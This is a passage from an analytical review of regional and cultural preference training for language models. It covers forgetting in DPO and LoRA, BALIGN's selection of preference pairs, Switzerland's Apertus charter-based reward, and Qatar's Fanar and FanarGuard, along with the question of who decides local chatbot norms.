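
These tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it is uncertain how much DPO or a reward model would reduce the diversity of answers. The incentive is similar, however, because a regional reward model will do well on accuracy if it always scores the majority's preferred answer highest. Best-of-N sampling will then give everyone that answer.

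### Mixing in general data and limiting the change

If training continues on general examples alongside the regional ones, a fall in general ability raises the loss, so training tends to correct it. The nearest test on regional material is the *Prism* experiment, which used 85% general data. But Aakanksha and colleagues give general-quality scores only for that mixture, so the scores do not show how much worse a pure safety set would have been. The fall in translation suggests that mixing protects only the skills that the mixture contains, so a developer who cares about code should presumably include code. *The Culture Funnel* proposes training on the whole mixture, with markers showing the examples' cultural content, instead of adding a separate cultural stage.

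Another remedy is to keep the trained model close to its starting point, which the constant $\beta$ controls in DPO. Kim and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 when training on general preferences, and lower values generally led to larger preference gains and more forgetting. The Community Alignment team, working with data about cultural values, had to strengthen the equivalent penalty to stop a model from breaking down, but they didn't measure its effect on mathematics or knowledge.

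How much a model loses also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) studied the reverse loss, where general training damages cultural knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma on two standard English language tasks. Its cultural scores hardly moved at a learning rate of 0.00001. At five times that rate they fell, and they fell sooner when the training updated the parts of the network with the most culture-related neurons. Limiting which parts change may therefore reduce the loss, though the experiment doesn't show that the same parts matter when the training data are regional.

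Small adapters limit the change in a different way. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. C-Mining and CulFiT both used LoRA adapters, CulFiT at rank 16, and neither lost general ability on the tests it ran. This is the only one of these remedies with a good record on cultural data, but neither team trained a version without the adapter, so something else may have preserved general ability. If Zhang, Xu and Zhang are right that flattening comes from too narrow a space for change, an adapter that narrows it further could protect mathematics but reduce diversity. Measuring mathematics and diversity in the same experiment would settle this.

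### Selecting pairs to limit forgetting

Kim and colleagues act on the data instead. Their method, BALIGN, gives every preference pair a risk score with three parts and trains only on the pairs with the lowest total:

- The first part measures how strongly the starting model already favours one answer, in average log-probability per token. A strong preference for the chosen answer leaves little to learn, while a strong preference for the rejected one takes a large change to reverse.
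- The second is the difference in length between the two answers.
- The third is how much vocabulary the pair shares with general benchmark data.

To check the first two parts, they sorted the pairs into fifths and trained on each separately. When they sorted by the model's existing preference, forgetting rose from 0.08 points in the safest fifth to 3.48 in the riskiest. Sorting by length produced a less steady rise, from 0.38 to 2.19. Shared vocabulary was only weakly related to forgetting but predicted smaller preference gains.

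The main comparison keeps 5% of the pairs. Each cell gives forgetting, then the gain in preference accuracy, in points:

| Pairs used | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

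A random 5% already removed between half and four-fifths of the forgetting, presumably because it meant a twentieth as many training steps. This complicates the worry that small regional sets overwrite general skills. A small set does little harm if training on it is short, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that training on CARE barely changed general benchmark scores. What selection adds most clearly is a better preference gain from the same number of pairs. (The gain counts how often the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. No one read the trained models' answers.)

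All of this evidence comes from HH-RLHF, and regional data would be harder to select from. Keeping 5% of CARE's Chinese training pairs would leave 76. The risk score could also remove the pairs that make a region distinctive, since it treats a pair as risky when the starting model strongly favours the answer that the annotator rejected. SCPO's weights have the same problem. BALIGN's is milder because, with its Llama settings, a disagreement adds only a third as much risk as an agreement of the same size. If people in a region like much shorter answers than the model usually gives, the pairs that show this are among the first that the length rule removes.

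## What developers of regional models report

Most of the experiments so far tuned small models to answer a research question. Several institutions have released chatbots meant for one country or region and published technical reports on how they trained them. Of these, the reports on Switzerland's Apertus and Qatar's Fanar describe preference training in the most detail. Both teams wanted a chatbot that follows local expectations, but language models did nearly all the judging, and neither team trained a reward model on local people's choices between answers.

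### Apertus and its two sources of reward

The Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between ETH Zurich, EPFL and other Swiss universities, built Apertus in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (2025), off-the-shelf reward models generally don't account for the values of a specific population. The team therefore used a general reward model for most prompts and a Swiss standard for the rest:

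- A Skywork model trained on 26 million general preference pairs scored answers to 380,537 prompts, mostly technical or factual.
- Qwen3-32B, an open chatbot from Alibaba, scored answers to 72,698 controversial prompts, some of them from PRISM. It read the Swiss AI Charter, a list of principles a little over two pages long, and rated how well each answer followed it from 1 to 9.

Qwen3-32B also classified prompts as controversial or not. It matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, who agreed with one another only 66% of the time. The Swiss standard covers contested values much better than manners. Qwen3-32B's instructions give "How do you write a professional email?" as an example of a question with broad consensus across worldviews, so a prompt like this would probably go to the general reward model, even though how formal such an email should be varies between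 countries.

Scores from a Skywork model and ratings from 1 to 9 are on different scales. The training algorithm, quantile reward policy optimization, avoids this problem by using only ranks. For each prompt, the team generated ten reference answers $y_1,\dots,y_{10}$ from Apertus as it was before preference training. The reward for an answer $y$ is the share of them that score no higher:

$$R_q(x,y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y_j)\le R(x,y)\}$$

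An answer that beats seven of the ten gets 0.7, whichever judge scored it and however narrow the wins.

To test the charter judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers worse step by step and checked whether the scores fell. The model's instructions suggested adding factual errors, typos and faulty logic, and leaving parts out. The test therefore shows that the judge notices poor answers, but it provides little evidence that the judge can tell which of two well-written answers better respects, say, the charter's principle of consensus. Qwen3-32B had also written some of the answers that it rated.

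### What Swiss residents approved

The developers wrote the charter's 11 articles themselves, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. They then surveyed 163 residents, recruited through Prolific and a university laboratory, and asked whether chatbots should follow each article. Leaving out neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed. With neutral answers included, the figure is 90.8%. (The published percentages fit about 185 respondents better than 163. Since 163 is 88% of 185, and the report puts the share who passed an attention check at about 88%, the percentages may include the people who failed it.)

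The team consulted residents only after writing the charter, and only about principles. No resident had to choose between two answers to a difficult question. Most people anywhere would probably agree that a chatbot should be accurate, polite and careful not to cause harm. The survey had no foreign comparison group, so it can't show whether the Swiss agree more than others. Residents also voted on whole articles of up to nine clauses, so a "yes" doesn't show that a resident supported every clause.

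In a second task, they ranked the articles by importance, putting verified facts and sound reasoning first. Collective decision-making, the article on consensus and local solutions, ranked among the lowest, although it is probably the most recognisably Swiss of the 11. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to revise the charter with wider public participation.

### Whether the charter changed the model

The regional test in *Apertus* is SwitzerlandQA, which has 9,167 multiple-choice questions per language on subjects such as Swiss history, festivals and health insurance. The smaller Apertus model scored 63.1%, ahead of a Llama model of the same size at 60.0%. The larger one scored 67.2%, behind a 70-billion-parameter Llama at 74.3%. The questions are factual and the charter contains no facts about Switzerland, so the scores can't show whether charter training worked. The main results also compare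 Apertus with other developers' models, not with an Apertus trained without the charter. Even a comparison with such a model would need care, because the charter also shaped 226 of the fine-tuning examples and the instructions that the team recommends for chatbots built on Apertus.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers the July 2026 release, does include scores from before and after preference training. Scores for following the charter rose by 22.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 21.3 in the 70-billion-parameter model. But chat scores also rose, by 8.7 and 25.9 points, and tool-use scores rose by about 13 in both, so part of the charter gain may come from better answers in general.

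The team tried a further stage, in which a judge model read the charter and each of the chatbot's answers and wrote advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The larger model became worse at mathematics, and the team dropped the stage from the release. They later traced the loss to a configuration error rather than to training on values. The settings of the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces, did not match those used in the previous stage. Other reported losses of general ability could have similarly mundane causes, which developers would miss if they stopped at the first bad score.

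### Fanar and its language-model judges

The Qatar Computing Research Institute built the second version of Fanar on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) reports training it with DPO on 280,000 preference pairs. Some pairs came from public datasets that the team translated into Arabic and adapted. For others, language models wrote a culturally suitable answer and an unsuitable one, which often came from models without safety training. Five general models from Google, Alibaba, Cohere and Meta scored the synthetic answers against the team's written criteria, and the team kept pairs whose scores differed by at least one point.

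Users had a small part in shaping Fanar's training data. The team sorted answers that users had flagged into categories, generated new training examples for each category, and paired disliked answers with improved ones. This feedback comes from real conversations, but a dislike shows only what one user rejected, and a language model still wrote the replacement.

Fanar and Google's own chatbot version of Gemma-3-27B start from the same base model, so their scores are the most useful comparison in the report:

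| Test | Fanar | Google's Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic cultural alignment (Fanar team's own test) | 4.32 | 3.34 |
| Arabic cultural values (ACVA) | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Arab culture (PalmX) | 72.7% | 70.7% |
| English general knowledge (MMLU) | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83.0% | 85.4% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| English conversation (MT-Bench) | 6.12 | 7.24 |

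Fanar leads by a wide margin on its developers' own cultural test and by 2 to 2.5 points on the two public ones. The developers ran their own test after each training stage and used such results to help choose training data, so they partly selected the model for doing well on that test.

The lower mathematics score doesn't show that cultural preferences reduced Fanar's general ability, because Google and the Qatari team trained their chatbots differently at almost every stage. Fanar's final weights are also an average of three versions, one of them fine-tuned for reasoning. To measure the effect of the cultural pairs, the team would have to repeat the training without them.

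Results for other Arabic-focused models suggest that more than Arabic text matters on the team's cultural test. AceGPT, Karnak and Jais scored between 3.25 and 3.37, about the same as Gemma and Llama, while ALLaM, a Saudi model with only 7 billion parameters, scored 4.10. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024), in *ALLaM*, credit extensive alignment with human preferences for much of their model's strength against larger ones. That alignment could explain the score, or the Saudi and Qatari developers may have had similar ideas about what a suitable answer is.

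### A filter that resembles a regional reward model

The Fanar team also trained FanarGuard, a small model that reads a prompt and a chatbot's answer and gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural alignment. The team uses it to filter the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but the cultural alignment score also works as a scalar reward model for a region, and a developer could use it unchanged for best-of-N sampling.

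FanarGuard was trained on 468,000 labelled pairs, and language models generated and judged the cultural examples among them. Its developers then compared its cultural scores with people's ratings of 1,448 answers. FanarGuard's scores were off by 0.79 points on average, about the same as those of the human annotators (0.80) and Qwen2.5-72B (0.80). On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, FanarGuard reached 0.54, Qwen2.5-72B 0.52 and the annotators 0.64. *Fanar 2.0* concludes that a small specialised model captures cultural alignment more reliably than large general ones. FanarGuard's lead over Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the large models, is tiny, so the clearer benefit is its smaller size, with 4 billion parameters instead of 72 billion.

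### Regional models without regional judges

Cohere trains models for many languages, and in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) it used a single general reward model of its own for all of them. That model ranked the answers for DPO and scored new answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked its rankings in several languages against those of GPT-4 Turbo, but agreement between two general models doesn't show that either one matches the preferences of people in Turkey or Vietnam.

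Other projects put much of their regional effort into training text. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models from AI Singapore's series for Southeast Asia. The team continued training Nvidia's Nemotron models on regional text, then used fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns from another model's word probabilities. Both models beat their Nemotron baselines overall on SEA-HELM, a regional benchmark, and the larger one improved in all seven languages. These gains are evidence for the procedure as a whole, and none of them can be attributed to people's preferences.

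Latam-GPT is a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on a further 300 billion tokens, many of them from Latin American sources, according to *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). More local text should help with facts and vocabulary, but it doesn't always make a model better than general ones. In the same paper, PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models on questions about Latin American culture.

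Reports like these show that a public institution can write down a local standard and apply it to tens of thousands of prompts. People also use the resulting models. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports more than four million downloads, along with weaknesses on key tasks. But the developers choose the tests, and they usually change the training text, the fine-tuning examples and the preference data at the same time.

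The same preference data can improve one model and worsen another, so a result from one model may not hold for the next. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) reports scores before and after training on a new Arabic preference set combined with CARE. With ordinary fine-tuning, Jais improved from 3.54 to 4.43 in Arabic, according to a language-model judge. The same data and method lowered Qwen's Arabic average from 3.98 to 3.57, mostly because its literacy score fell sharply, but gave Qwen its best English result.

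### Who decides what is local

Someone sets the standard for every chatbot, and when a Swiss or Qatari developer uses a general reward model, it is the people who supplied and labelled the model's training data. Most of them have never been affected by the result. A national institution at least works under local law and can publish its principles, as the Swiss team did, so that residents can object to a particular clause.

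Governments also have a practical motive for backing regional models. *Fanar* (2025) states that Qatar's communications ministry sponsored the first Fanar to enable "sovereign AI technology development". A Saudi government authority built ALLaM. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, argues in Blick's *Apertus 2.0* that access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed. This is a good reason for a country to have its own model, but it doesn't justify giving that model the majority's opinions, since a country could run its own servers and still let users decide how closely the model follows local customs.

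The answers that *Fanar 2.0* labels as safe but culturally misaligned illustrate the worry about national control most clearly. When a user whose parents disapprove of their lifestyle asks whether to keep a distance, the chatbot replies that setting boundaries is fine. Another user asks how to make Caribbean cake, and the chatbot gives the traditional recipe, which contains rum. A third asks whether sex before marriage is permissible, and the chatbot says it is a personal choice between consenting people.

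Many people in Qatar would probably agree with these labels. But Arabic speakers also include Lebanese Christians and secular Tunisians, and the person asking about their parents has already gone against the family's expectations. A single cultural score will conflict with the preferences of some of the users it is meant to serve. *Fanar 2.0* also lists political and regional sensitivities among the subjects of its cultural training. Residents may disagree with the official view on those subjects, and a state-sponsored developer may have trouble finding out because people who disagree have reason to keep quiet.

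The Swiss charter carries less of this risk because the AI is meant to acknowledge several worldviews and not favour one culture. However, under one clause the AI should also encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". That suits Swiss political tradition, but a user campaigning for rapid change could fairly call it taking sides.

Users could have more influence in future. Blick reports that since September 2026, people who choose Apertus in Lumo, Proton's assistant, can agree to share anonymised chats with the researchers. These chats would show what people ask for in ordinary use. However, the volunteers may not resemble the Swiss population, and the researchers may not be able to tell from anonymised records which of them live in Switzerland.

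FanarGuard's design is another partial remedy. It scores harm and cultural alignment separately, so a company that runs it can relax the cultural threshold and keep the safety threshold strict, but the person who asked for the cake recipe still has no say in where the company sets the cultural threshold.
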